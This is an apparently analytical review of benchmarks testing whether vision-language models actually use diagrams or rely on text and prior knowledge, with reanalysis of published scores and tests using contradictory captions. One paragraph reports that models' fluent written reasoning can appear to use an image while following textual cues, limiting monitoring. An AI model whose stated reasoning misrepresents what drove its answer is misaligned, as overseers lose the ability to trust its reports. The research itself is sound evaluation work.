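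The students' scores also help show whether a fact moved into the figure or disappeared from the problem. When the lengths moved from the text to the drawing, the students lost only 2.6 points, so the drawings were readable, and GPT-4V's loss of 7.0 points probably reflects trouble reading them. When the text no longer mentioned relations such as parallel lines, the students lost 9.5 points and GPT-4V lost 6.5. Some of these problems may no longer have contained enough information, because two lines that look parallel may not be, and a careful solver might refuse to assume that they are.

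Zhang and colleagues infer from the small losses of most models at this step that the models perceive such relations fairly well. That doesn't follow for the weaker models. LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.6% before the relations were removed and 7.4% afterwards, both below chance, so its score could not have fallen much.

The same group extended the approach to physics, chemistry and biology in SciVerse, a 2025 benchmark. As *DISSECT* describes it, SciVerse has three versions of each question that differ in how much of the necessary science the text supplies, and two that rely more on the image. A model that fails a question without the science but passes when the text supplies it was missing knowledge, and may have read the figure correctly. SciVerse has no version without an image, so it can't measure how accurately models answer from the text alone.

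### One image, several questions

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the image fixed and changed the question. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks, including AI2D, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. It rewrote the original question to depend more on the image, made two more by combining simpler sub-questions, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. The fourth should give away the least because it has no link to the original wording.

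All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, fell from 50.2% on the original questions to 15.9%. Singla and colleagues attribute such differences to how much each wording lets a model answer from text.

InternVL3.5-8B probably scored lower because the new questions were harder. In the paper's own test without images, it answered 6.7% of the original questions and 3.7% of the hardest ones, so only about 3 of the 34 points it lost can come from questions it could answer from the text alone. Gemini was instructed to write extremely challenging questions, and Claude rated the average difficulty at 2.50 out of 5 for the original questions and 4.07 for the hardest set. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers in that set, compared with 12% to 22% in the others.

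The test without images is better evidence for visual dependence. The six open models tested this way scored between 5.2% and 8.7% on the original questions and between 2.2% and 3.9% on the hardest. Singla and colleagues did not run the test on commercial models, partly because of the cost.

The scores of the stronger models on the hardest questions are also unreliable. The paper reports 31.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model's scores on the six image categories add up to 47.6%. This sum is exactly 16.0 points above the reported score for four models and 6.0 points above it for two others, which suggests a systematic mistake. For the five weaker models, the sum matches the reported score.

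In a further experiment that comes closer to moving information, Singla and colleagues gave the models the image, the new question, and simpler questions about the same image with their correct answers. Average accuracy rose by about 18 points when the simpler questions were the sub-questions from which Gemini had built the new question. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had failed to put the visual evidence together. But each answered sub-question also states a fact about the picture in text. If the question asks for the current through R1, and the prompt adds that the two resistors are in series, the model no longer has to trace the wires.

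### From coordinates to drawings

Moving facts into the figure can also make a problem easier. *NoReGeo*, by Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, contains 2,500 short geometry problems, each in three forms, that a model must answer without written working. The text form lists the coordinates of the points. The points-only form shows labelled points on a grid, and the text implies which ones to join. The full drawing adds the lines, and its text contains only the question. Going from the points-only form to the full drawing therefore moves the connections out of the text, as in the second wording of the circuit question.

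Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, did much better on several tasks after this move. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 100% at judging whether three points lie on one line, and from 3.4% to 79.0% on midpoints, areas and perimeters. These gains are hard to reconcile with a general preference for text. Another open model, InternVL2.5-8B, did worse on segment lengths and intersections, falling from 60.7% to 32.7%.

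Abdullaeva and colleagues' averages across models don't support their conclusion that full drawings consistently give the best results. Drawings with only points come first in four of the nine categories, full drawings in three, and text in two. The comparison with text is particularly weak because, in the detailed results, the text scores come from different models than the picture scores. One row also looks like a copying error, because all 13 scores for LLaVA-Mini with full drawings are identical to those for Qwen2.5-7B with text.

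Even a clean comparison would have the problem that the full drawing takes less work to use than the points and the text, although it contains the same information. For example, three points lie on one line if the line drawn through them doesn't bend, and a bend is easier to see than the alignment of three separate dots. Human scores on all three forms would show how much less work the drawing takes, but Abdullaeva and colleagues tested people only on the points.

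### When the question is part of the image

MathVerse's vision-only version and one setting of MMMU-Pro, the university-level benchmark, put the whole question inside the image. The model then has to find and read the question before it can use the figure, as a chatbot does when people send it a photo of a homework page.

This setting provides no separate text, but it doesn't ensure that a model uses the diagram, because the question and options are still printed in the image. A model that can read them can ignore the diagram and take the same shortcuts as before. It could therefore score well without using the diagram, or score poorly only because it misread the question.

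*DISSECT* allows a comparison on scientific figures. It presents each of 12,000 chemistry and biology questions in five ways:

- the image with the question as text
- the question alone
- the image with the question printed on it
- the image with labels added by people, and the question as text
- the question with the model's own description of the image in place of the image.

Printing the question on the image lowered accuracy by an average of 8.6 points in chemistry and 6.9 in biology, calculated from the scores for the 17 models listed. The paper reports somewhat larger average drops. Accuracy may have fallen more in chemistry because the subscripts and bond lines in formulas are close in size to the printed words.

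The question-only scores show how well a model could do by ignoring the picture. Even after the annotators' screening, GPT-5 got 51.2% of the biology questions right without the image, compared with 78.3% with it. One of the paper's examples asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body, which can be answered from textbook knowledge. In chemistry, removing the image lowered GPT-5's score from 71.2% to 24.3%.

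A tester can use problems without figures to measure how much of the loss comes from reading text from an image. *VisTIRA* (2026) compares mathematics problems given as text and as pictures of the same text. GPT-5 scored 79.9% on the text and 73.9% on the pictures. This 6-point loss is not far below the 8.8 points it lost on *DISSECT*'s chemistry questions, though the two sets of problems are too different for a close comparison. Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, lost only 1.1 points. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports larger losses on prompts that mix text and images. They average 10.1 points for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and often exceed 15 points for other models.

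van Sprang (2026) gives models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. As another control, it asks them to copy out the text in a separate task. The benchmark leaves out questions that are longer than 800 characters or contain mathematical typesetting, to keep the copying easy. If a model copies a question perfectly but still answers it wrongly from the image, small print does not explain the error.

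Researchers can also test whether a picture matters by giving models only the text that software extracts from it. *GSM8K-V* (2025) does this with school word problems that it turns into pictures. Accuracy was very low, so the problems depend on more than their printed words. On a benchmark that puts the question inside the image, the same test would in effect measure image-free accuracy.

Legibility depends on more than size. *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues) presents university mathematics problems with the original figure, a hand-drawn copy, a photograph, or no figure. If a model does well with the original but badly with the photograph, it has trouble with image quality, since the mathematics is the same. For a dense schematic, it would be useful to add an enlarged version. If accuracy recovers when the junction dots are bigger, the model was already able to follow the connections.

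### Reading a figure and using it

A model may also read every part of a figure correctly but fail to work with what it has read. *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with number puzzles laid out like crosswords. Equations with missing numbers run along rows and columns and cross each other, so solving one may supply a number for another. The paper's benchmark, CrossMath, has 250 test puzzles, each given as an image and as a text table with the same cells. People checked that the two forms contained the same information, so CrossMath avoids the doubt about lost facts that affects MathVerse.

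Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus filled in every blank correctly in 92.8% of the puzzles when they were given as text and in 12.4% when they were given as images. Xu and colleagues tested only models from the Qwen family, so other models may have a smaller gap.

They argue that misreading the images is not the main cause. Their best evidence is that the models made few errors when asked to convert the images into text tables. Their other arguments are weaker. Training Qwen3.5-9B on puzzle images raised the share of image puzzles it fully solved from 3.2% to 48.5%, but training can improve reading as well as reasoning. They also argue that misreading would lower accuracy by the same amount however many steps a blank required, whereas accuracy fell steeply as the number of steps increased.

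Reading errors accumulate over multiple steps. If the first step needs two numbers from the grid and each later step needs one more, a one-step blank depends on two correct readings and a four-step blank on five. Qwen3.5-27B got 42.26% of the one-step blanks right from images. If misreading were the only problem and the errors were independent, it would have read each number correctly about 65% of the time (0.65² ≈ 0.42) and all five numbers correctly about 12% of the time (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12). Its actual accuracy on blanks that took four or more steps was 5.88%, so misreading alone could produce most of the fall.

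A model may also read a number correctly without knowing which equation it belongs to. Removing the borders between cells hurt the models more than changing the font, colours or background. Circuits pose the same difficulty, because a model can read every label and still not know what is connected to what. Xu and colleagues later suggest that perception, and the step from image to text, may be the main bottleneck, since larger models did much better on the text puzzles but not clearly better on the images.

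A more direct test is to let the model transcribe the image and then answer from its own transcription. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) does this with text problems turned into images. The total loss then splits into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image),

where each word stands for the accuracy with that input. The first part is the cost of misreading. The second is a loss that remains even though the model can extract the content. Models in these experiments recovered the problems well but still did worse when they answered directly from the image. For a circuit, a tester can go further and replace the drawing with its netlist, a text list of the components and their connections, which contains no reading errors at all.

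*DISSECT* applies the same idea to scientific figures. The model describes the image, then answers from that description without seeing the image again. All 14 open models scored higher this way than with the image, by 5.6 to 10.5 points in chemistry and 3.7 to 8.6 in biology. The three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, gained less than one point.

Describing the image first may give the model more time to work on the problem, so the researchers ran three controls on the chemistry questions. They asked the model to reason step by step, switched on its built-in reasoning mode if it had one, and let it answer with both its description and the image. The results for InternVL3-78B, a large open model, were typical of the open models without a built-in reasoning mode.

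| What the model did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered from the image | 62.4% |
| Reasoned step by step from the image | 64.7% |
| Described the image, then answered with the description and the image | 63.6% |
| Described the image, then answered with the description alone | 68.9% |

Working through more steps helped InternVL3-78B a little, but most of the gain came only when the image was removed. A built-in reasoning mode recovered more of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 63.8% from the image, 67.3% in that mode and 69.4% from its own description without the image. This is still good evidence that these open models could extract more from a figure than they used when answering from it directly, but it doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

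The description can reflect reasoning as well as reading, because the model sees the question while it writes. In the paper's example, the question asks which chemical group is circled, and the description already names the group. Oddly, all three commercial models gained exactly 0.8 points in chemistry from using their descriptions, and all three scored exactly 2.6 points higher again when they reasoned step by step from the image.

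The version with labels added by people has a similar weakness. It raised GPT-5's accuracy in chemistry from 71.2% to 79.1%, and *DISSECT* treats such gains as accuracy the model had lost to imperfect perception. But in the same example the label also names the circled group, so part of the gain may come from labels that state the answer.

Abdullaeva and colleagues tested the visual encoder separately. They left CLIP, a widely used encoder, unchanged and trained linear probes on its output to answer eight kinds of yes/no question about full geometric drawings. Accuracy averaged 92.6%, although it was only 68% for perpendicular lines. Much of the geometry was therefore available in the encoder's output. But the probes were trained on 10,000 images for each kind of question, while the vision-language models answered without such training.

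### Adding a figure the model doesn't need

None of this shows that models prefer text. In the image-only version of a CrossMath puzzle, the numbers aren't in the text, so a poor score can't result from choosing the text over the image. A preference for text can affect the answer only when the text and image contain the same facts, or when the text offers a shortcut.

When Xu and colleagues gave the models the text table and the image together, Qwen3.5-Plus solved 74.8% of the puzzles, compared with 92.8% from the table alone. The newer Qwen3.6-Plus did best with both, at 79.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reason mainly in text and make little real use of visual evidence, but the image clearly made Qwen3.5-Plus's answers worse. If the model had ignored the image, it would have kept its score of 92.8%.

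A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it followed the image or the text. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, examined 18 models and found that long, fluent reasoning can appear to rely on the image while following cues in the text. When the text and the figure agree, the final answer doesn't show which one the model used either, because both lead to the same result. To find out, a tester has to make them disagree, for example by adding a description that contradicts the figure.

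## Tests in which the text contradicts the figure

Suppose a drawing shows the 4-ohm and 8-ohm resistors in parallel, but the prompt describes them as in series. A model that follows the drawing answers 3 amperes, and a model that follows the description answers 1 ampere. A description that contradicts the figure is called a spurious caption. Researchers have tried false text with engineering figures, geometric drawings and charts, and it lowered accuracy for almost every model. It is harder to say when following the text is a mistake, because people's descriptions of figures are usually true.

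### A false caption on an engineering problem

In *EEE-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two models this way on 2,860 problems in electrical and electronics engineering. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption for each figure, and GPT-4 made a spurious version by changing a small part that was important to the caption's meaning. The researchers placed a caption, labeled "Image caption context", before the question and told the model to answer from the figure. The table shows accuracy in percent.

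| Model and problems | No caption | Ordinary caption | Spurious caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all problems | 46.78 | 45.35 | 38.99 |
| GPT-4o, circuit theory | 40.88 | 42.23 | 33.11 |
| GPT-4o, electronic devices | 56.16 | 57.99 | 44.75 |
| GPT-4o, communication systems | 60.40 | 48.51 | 45.54 |
| GPT-4o, signals and systems | 46.38 | 44.93 | 44.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all problems | 41.99 | not run | 35.21 |

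In one problem, a graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays level, and the model must choose the matching formula. The answer is tε(t) − (t − 1)ε(t − 1), where ε(t) jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. GPT-4o got this right without a caption. When given the spurious caption, which changed "increasing" to "decreasing", it chose (1 − t)ε(t) − (1 − t)ε(t − 1), which describes a line falling from 1 to 0. The caption Li and colleagues print also has a false slope and false values to match, although they present the change as a single word. It still places the start of the line at zero and calls the function a ramp, so it contradicts itself as well as the graph.

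Li and colleagues compare scores with false captions to scores with no caption, which gives a loss of 7.8 points for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also lost 1.4 points with its own ordinary captions, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of caption. By that measure, the false content lowered the score by 6.4 points. Random guessing scores 17.45% on this benchmark, so the 6.4 points are almost a quarter of GPT-4o's performance above chance.

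The choice of baseline matters most in communication systems, where GPT-4o lost 14.9 points in total, 11.9 of them with the ordinary caption alone. In circuit theory, the ordinary caption raised the score slightly, and the spurious one lowered it by 9.1 points relative to the ordinary caption. Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of 6.8 points can't be divided this way because the researchers did not run it with ordinary captions.

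Li and colleagues call this behaviour "laziness" and conclude that models don't try to read a figure when the text supplies the relevant information. The averages aren't enough to establish this, because GPT-4 may often have altered a detail that was irrelevant to the question, and a model could then rely on the false caption and still answer correctly. It would help to know how many of the new wrong answers match the false caption, as the one in the graph problem does.

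Selecting problems more strictly would also help. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), which tests models on images that contradict their expectations, counts a case as a conflict only if the model gives the competing answer without the image. For EEE-Bench, this would mean showing a model the spurious caption without the figure and keeping only the problems where the caption leads it to a wrong answer.

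GPT-4o lost a similar amount, 8.4 points, when Li and colleagues added spurious captions to MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with figures. Both models they tested date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

### False statements about geometry

Engineering problems mix reading with a lot of calculation, whereas *Math Blind* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues), a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses questions that a person can answer at a glance. They ask what shape something is, how many shapes there are, how two elements are related, and where a shape is. A program draws the plane figures from lists of shapes and relations, and the correct answers come from those lists. The benchmark has 1,609 questions and also covers solid shapes and simple graphs.

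On plane geometry, GPT-4o scored 58.4% on shapes, 53.2% on counting and 62.5% on relations, but only 1.1% on location. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model listed on the *Math Blind* project page, scored 56.9%, 54.8%, 67.0% and 0.0% on the same four tasks, in that order.

The near-zero scores on location show that these models can't locate shapes precisely in the required format, but they may still be able to locate them roughly. The model has to give the coordinates of a box around the shape, and the answer counts as correct only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box is at least 65% of the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is a quarter of its width too far to the left shares only 0.75/1.25, or 60%, and fails. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 18.5% while the 32-billion-parameter version scored zero, which suggests that some models wrote coordinates in a format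 the scoring wasn't designed to handle.

*Math Blind* concludes that weak perception of diagrams leads to "blind faith in text", a phrase Deng and colleagues had used in 2025 for models that rely on text over images. The test behind this conclusion is in an earlier version of the paper, *MATHGLANCE* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added text to the relation questions in plane geometry. In one condition the text was irrelevant, such as a remark about colours. In the other it contradicted the figure, for example by describing two parallel lines as perpendicular. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the nine models.

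| Model | No added text | Irrelevant text | Contradictory text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 63.5 | 38.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60.0 | 49.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.0 | 48.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| SVE-Math-DeepSeek-7B | 51.0 | 49.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.0 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 32.0 | 34.5 | 3.5 |

Across the eight models with a score in every condition, irrelevant text lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points and contradictory text lowered them by 27.7, so extra text alone explains very little of the loss. Confusion doesn't explain it either. No question had more than four options, so guessing would score at least 25% on average. Five of the seven models in the table scored below that, so they must have been choosing the false answer they were given.

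This is stronger evidence about diagrams than EEE-Bench provides, because the false statement always concerns the relation the question asks about. However, the models tested are no newer than those in EEE-Bench.

Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *ChitraMiti*, ran a similar test on more recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-26B. The problems are in Bengali, and each comes with a geometric drawing and a structured description of it. When the description was accurate, the drawing added almost nothing. Gemma-4-26B, for example, scored 28.7% with the drawing alone, 34.0% with the description alone, and 34.0% with both. The researchers then changed one spatial relation in each description and left the drawing unchanged. All five models scored lower, by 2.2 to 12.0 points.

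Those losses are less certain than they look. Reza and colleagues altered the descriptions for only 200 problems but compared the results with the original scores on the full test set of 1,000, which ranged from 16.2% to 34.0%. Some of the difference may come from the selection of problems, and on 200 problems a loss of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers also write that the false text misled even the strongest model on most problems, but the scores don't show that, since every model got most of the problems wrong even with accurate descriptions.

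### Charts against written reports

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested whether models simply prefer text, in which case damage to the image should hardly matter when text is available. They made one source progressively harder to read while the other stayed clear. For one part of the study, they built 229 questions, each with a chart that supports one answer and a written report that supports another. They labelled the chart and report Source A and Source B in the prompt and told the model that neither had priority. They blurred the chart and added visual noise, or deleted and replaced characters in the report.

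They measured a model's preference by the margin

m = log p(report's answer) − log p(chart's answer),

with each term averaged over the tokens of the answer. A positive margin favours the report. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, the heaviest damage to the chart typically moved the margin 2.7 towards the report, which makes the report's answer about 16 times as probable relative to the chart's, per token. The heaviest damage to the report moved it only 1.5 towards the chart, a factor of about 4.5.

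All six open models scored this way, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters, reacted more strongly to damage to the chart. Two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern in their written answers. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the chart whenever a report offers an answer, because blurring the chart should then not change their preference.

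The other part of the study paired a picture of one arithmetic word problem with the text of another. Here the pattern reversed, and five of the six open models reacted more to damaged text. On the larger of two problem sets, damaging the text moved LLaVA-OneVision-7B's margin by 2.0, while damaging the picture moved it by 0.02. But these pictures contain only words, so this part of the study has no bearing on diagrams. The study's charts are figures, but reading the height of a bar is a different task from following a wire in a diagram.

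Ghosh and colleagues could not identify what causes the reversal. When they replaced the charts with pictures of tables containing the same numbers, damaging the image still affected the models more, so bars and axes are not necessary for the effect. The pattern also remained after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when the model had only that source. However, the answer in the report was explicit, while a model had to find the chart's answer among the marks. The margin also does not always favour the same source as the written answer. On the arithmetic problems, the two agreed in 75.4% of the cases where the written answer matched one of the sources.

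Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation of why preferences change from task to task. They borrow it from research on how people combine sight with touch or hearing. If s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, then

s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

Here π₀ is the model's preference before it receives the text or the image. e_T measures how far the text alone shifts that preference, and e_V measures how far the image alone shifts it. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for a given model and dataset, and show whether the model gives one source more weight than the other when it has both.

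The researchers fitted the weights on examples with at most one damaged source, then predicted preferences on new examples in which both were damaged. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in these preferences across four small open models. A rule that follows whichever source the model is more confident about did much worse, so these models apparently blend the two sources.

On undamaged examples, the text's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's for every model and dataset, but Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images. Whether Qwen3.5-4B followed the text depended on the product of these two ratios. On scanned documents, an evidence ratio of 1.44 and a weight ratio of 0.66 gave a product of 0.95, and the model leaned towards the image. On real-world photographs, ratios of 2.88 and 0.68 gave 1.94, and it leaned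 towards the text. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time even though it gives images more weight.

None of these examples are technical diagrams, but the documents are a fair comparison because their answers also depend on fine detail. Even a mild blur switched Qwen3.5-4B's average preference on documents from the image to the text. Shrinking a dense schematic before the model receives it could well have the same effect.

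However, Barua and colleagues measure the strength of textual evidence, e_T, by how far the passage shifts the model's output, so e_T will be high for a model that accepts any text it is given. The formula shows that such a model doesn't necessarily give text extra weight when an image is also present, but it can't show that the text should have had so much influence.

### Misreading the figure or overruling it

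A model that repeats a false caption may have been unable to read the figure, or it may have read the figure correctly and answered from the text anyway. *Math Blind* favours the first explanation, while Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models with images such as a blue banana, where the competing answer, yellow, comes from the model's general knowledge. Linear probes could recover the colour from an early layer about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The strength of this internal signal predicted the model's answer poorly (a correlation of 0.198), while the gap between the two answers in the final layer predicted it much better (0.847). The researchers conclude that the models encode the visual information well and that the errors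 come from how they resolve the conflict.

That may be true of bananas but not of diagrams. The colour of a large object is about the easiest thing to read from an image, whereas the models in *Math Blind* failed on around 40% or more of simple questions about plane figures, even when nothing contradicted the figures. In the banana test, the competing answer also came from training rather than from the prompt, and a model may handle those two kinds of conflict differently.

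The scores on relation questions allow a rough comparison of the two explanations for diagrams. Suppose a model either reads a relation correctly or guesses, and that it follows the false statement only when it would otherwise have guessed. Its score with contradictory text should then equal its score without added text minus its correct guesses. The benchmark's mix of four-option and true/false questions has an average chance level of about 31%. If the relation questions have the same mix, the correction used earlier for image-free accuracy, (A − c) / (1 − c), gives the following percentages.

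| Model | Predicted with contradictory text | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 38 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42 | 18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 30 |
| SVE-Math-DeepSeek-7B | 29 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 1 | 4 |

Weak reading of the figure is enough to explain the whole loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which may have followed the text only where they could not read the figure. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B lost slightly more than weak reading predicts. InternVL2.5-8B lost far more, so it probably followed the text on many relations that it had read correctly, and SVE-Math-DeepSeek-7B seems to have done the same to a lesser degree. If most of the relation questions had four options, the predicted scores would be higher, and text overriding correct readings would explain more of the loss in every model.

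Both explanations therefore seem right, in proportions that vary by model. Sun and colleagues argue that weaker perception makes a model more vulnerable, citing the contrast between InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But InternVL2.5-8B read relations better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when no text interfered, so the contrast supports the opposite view.

Counting tests give better evidence that models defer to the text more when the task is harder. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that state the wrong number of objects in an image. As the true number rises, models stop correcting the prompt. The objects become harder to count, but the prompt remains equally false. This test would be easy to run on circuits by adding components and keeping the false statement the same.

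### When it is reasonable to believe the text

People who add a description to a diagram usually know something about it. An engineer might upload an old schematic and mention that the two resistors are now in parallel. A student might explain a faint line in a photograph of a worksheet. A model that always relied on the image over such descriptions would be less useful, and a test in which every description is false makes relying on the text look like a defect even though it is usually reasonable.

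A model can be right to follow the text when it contradicts the figure. Suppose a model can tell whether a drawing shows a series or a parallel circuit 80% of the time, and 95% of the descriptions it receives are true. It reads a circuit as parallel, but the description is of a series circuit. If the two kinds of error are independent, the odds in favour of the description are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or 19 to 4, so following the description in such cases will be right 83% of the time. In a test where every description is false, the same policy is wrong whenever the description and the model's reading disagree.

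Barua et al. and Ghosh et al. avoid this problem by treating neither answer as correct. Their results show which source a model follows, so counting every choice of the text as an error would misuse them.

EEE-Bench is different because Li and colleagues told the models to answer from the figure. This instruction rules out the case of the engineer with the old schematic, where the text is meant to replace part of the drawing. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a caption is also evidence of what the figure shows. A model that has trouble reading a graph could use the caption to help interpret it and still be following the instruction. The test would be fairer if the prompt also warned that the caption might be wrong.

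The condition with irrelevant text checks whether longer prompts simply distract models, which would lower accuracy without showing that models trust the text. Irrelevant text had so little effect in the geometry test that the losses there must come from what the false statements asserted. Relying on those statements can still be reasonable, because a model that can't read a relation from the figure does no worse by accepting the user's description than by guessing.

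Deferring to the text is clearly a mistake when the model can read the figure and the question is about the figure. It therefore matters whether the model answers the same question correctly without the false text, preferably several times to reduce the role of luck. InternVL2.5-8B probably made this mistake often in the geometry test. The graph problem from EEE-Bench is another good example, because GPT-4o had chosen the right formula without a caption, the instruction pointed it to the figure, and the caption contradicted itself, which gave it a reason to check.

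In most of these cases, the best response would be to point out the disagreement. A model could answer 3 amperes and add that the description has the resistors in series but the drawing shows them in parallel. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model does this, and Ghosh and colleagues' test can't detect it either because their prompt requires a single answer. Yet for some uses, such as checking a schematic against a written specification, finding disagreements is the whole task. A model that relies on the specification to report what the drawing shows will approve faulty schematics.

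## Tests that set the drawn relations against prior knowledge

A false caption puts a competing answer in the prompt, but for many diagrams the model can already answer from prior knowledge. If it knows that foxes eat rabbits, it can answer "What eats the rabbit?" from the labels of a food web alone. It will nearly always be right, because people draw food webs to match real feeding relationships. Ordinary quality checks don't catch this. For *Semantic Parsing to Probabilistic Programs for Situated Question Answering* (2016), crowd workers wrote about 5,000 exam-style questions on some 500 food webs. The researchers kept a question if at least two of three workers answered it correctly, which shows that people can answer it but not that they need the drawing.

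A tester can change the arrows in a diagram so that they contradict what a model already knows. In a food web, an arrow usually runs from the food to the eater, so an arrow from "fox" to "rabbit" means that rabbits eat foxes. The tester can also replace the animals with letters, or with things that have no known relation, so that the answer can be found only from the arrows. A model that reads the arrows should do equally well on the original diagram and both altered versions, while a model that relies on prior knowledge should do worse on the altered ones.

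| How the model answers | Familiar arrows | Arbitrary arrows | Reversed arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrows | Right | Right | Right |
| Can't read the arrows and guesses | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Can't read the arrows and falls back on known facts | Right | Chance | Familiar answer |
| Can read the arrows but prefers known facts | Right | Right | Familiar answer |

Diagrams with reversed arrows show whether a model answers from known facts, and diagrams with arbitrary arrows show whether it can read the drawing. Both tests are necessary, but few studies have included both.

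### Random arrows and real food webs

Hou and colleagues compared arbitrary diagrams with real ones. To make the arbitrary diagrams, a program placed two to nine everyday things, as words or icons, and drew arrows between random pairs. The 1,001 real diagrams came from AI2D and the food-web collection, and include 462 food chains and webs, 205 life cycles and 77 simple circuits. Every question had four options. Recognition questions asked which entity or connection was in the diagram, and counting questions asked how many there were.

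The paper's text describes six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B. Its tables add Molmo and two other sizes of Qwen2-VL. The accuracies below, in percent, are for step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | Nine models, recognition | Nine models, counting | GPT-4o, recognition | GPT-4o, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: entities, shown as words | 87.5 | 81.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
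| Synthetic: arrows between random pairs | 58.9 | 52.6 | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| Synthetic: arrows between related words | 70.9 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Real: relations, no background knowledge needed | 60.0 | 52.0 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Real: relations, background knowledge needed | 68.7 | 54.5 | 84.1 | 72.9 |

The models found entities much more easily than relations. That gap alone doesn't show whether they rely on prior knowledge, since an arrow may be harder to read than a word. Synthetic diagrams may also look unlike anything in the training data. Hou and colleagues varied arrowhead size, colour and line width, and accuracy hardly changed. But they varied these at random, so some lines became thinner, and a loss from those could have cancelled out a gain from thicker lines.

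The diagrams with related words are a better control. The same program drew them in the same style, but it connected only pairs of words with similar meanings. Recognition rose by 12 points, which an unfamiliar drawing style can't explain. Fewer or clearer arrows are also an unlikely explanation, because they should have improved counting too, and counting barely improved. The models were probably guessing that related things are connected. If the wrong options paired unrelated words, the models could have guessed this way without the diagram. A run without the images would show how often they could do so.

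The questions about real food webs came in two wordings, "Which entity is connected to Shrew?" and "Which is the predator of Shrew?" Only the second requires knowledge of biology. It should also be harder, because the direction of the arrow matters, yet models did 8.7 points better on average on questions of this kind. For food webs, this is good evidence of recall, one of the shortcuts that Chi and colleagues set out to measure. But the average also includes circuit questions, whose two wordings hardly differ in the knowledge they require. One asks which "entity" is connected to the bulb "by the line", and the other asks which "electronic component" is connected to it "by the wire".

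In Hou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o seems to have read most of the connections and used knowledge to fill in some of the rest. When the arrows were random, so that knowledge couldn't help, it picked the connected pair 76.6% of the time, or 69% after correcting for chance. These questions ignored direction, so the model might do worse if it had to say which way the arrow pointed. Hou and colleagues conclude that the models can barely identify relations and that their success on real diagrams is an illusion, but the scores don't support such a strong conclusion.

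The effect of complexity supports the same conclusion. Hou and colleagues sorted the real diagrams into five groups by number of entities. With more entities, accuracy on entity questions stayed roughly level while accuracy on relation questions fell noticeably. They take this as further evidence against real understanding of relations. But a model that relied only on recall should have kept its score, because foxes eat rabbits whether a food web shows four species or twenty. The fall suggests that the models followed arrows in the simpler diagrams and lost track of them in the crowded ones. The subject matter may also have differed between groups, since a life cycle has only a few stages and a food web can have many species.

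Only one of their tests uses a drawing that contradicts prior knowledge, and it covers one food web and one model. They asked GPT-4o to name a predator and count the food chains, first with the original arrows, then with no arrows, then with random ones. It gave the same answers each time, although the random arrows had changed the correct number of chains to four. Answers that follow familiar facts instead of the drawing are the right kind of evidence that a model relies on prior knowledge, but two questions about one diagram can't show how common this is. The number of chains in a particular drawing is also not general knowledge, so GPT-4o may have inferred it from the animals or memorized this diagram from a public dataset.

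### Familiar pictures with an unfamiliar detail

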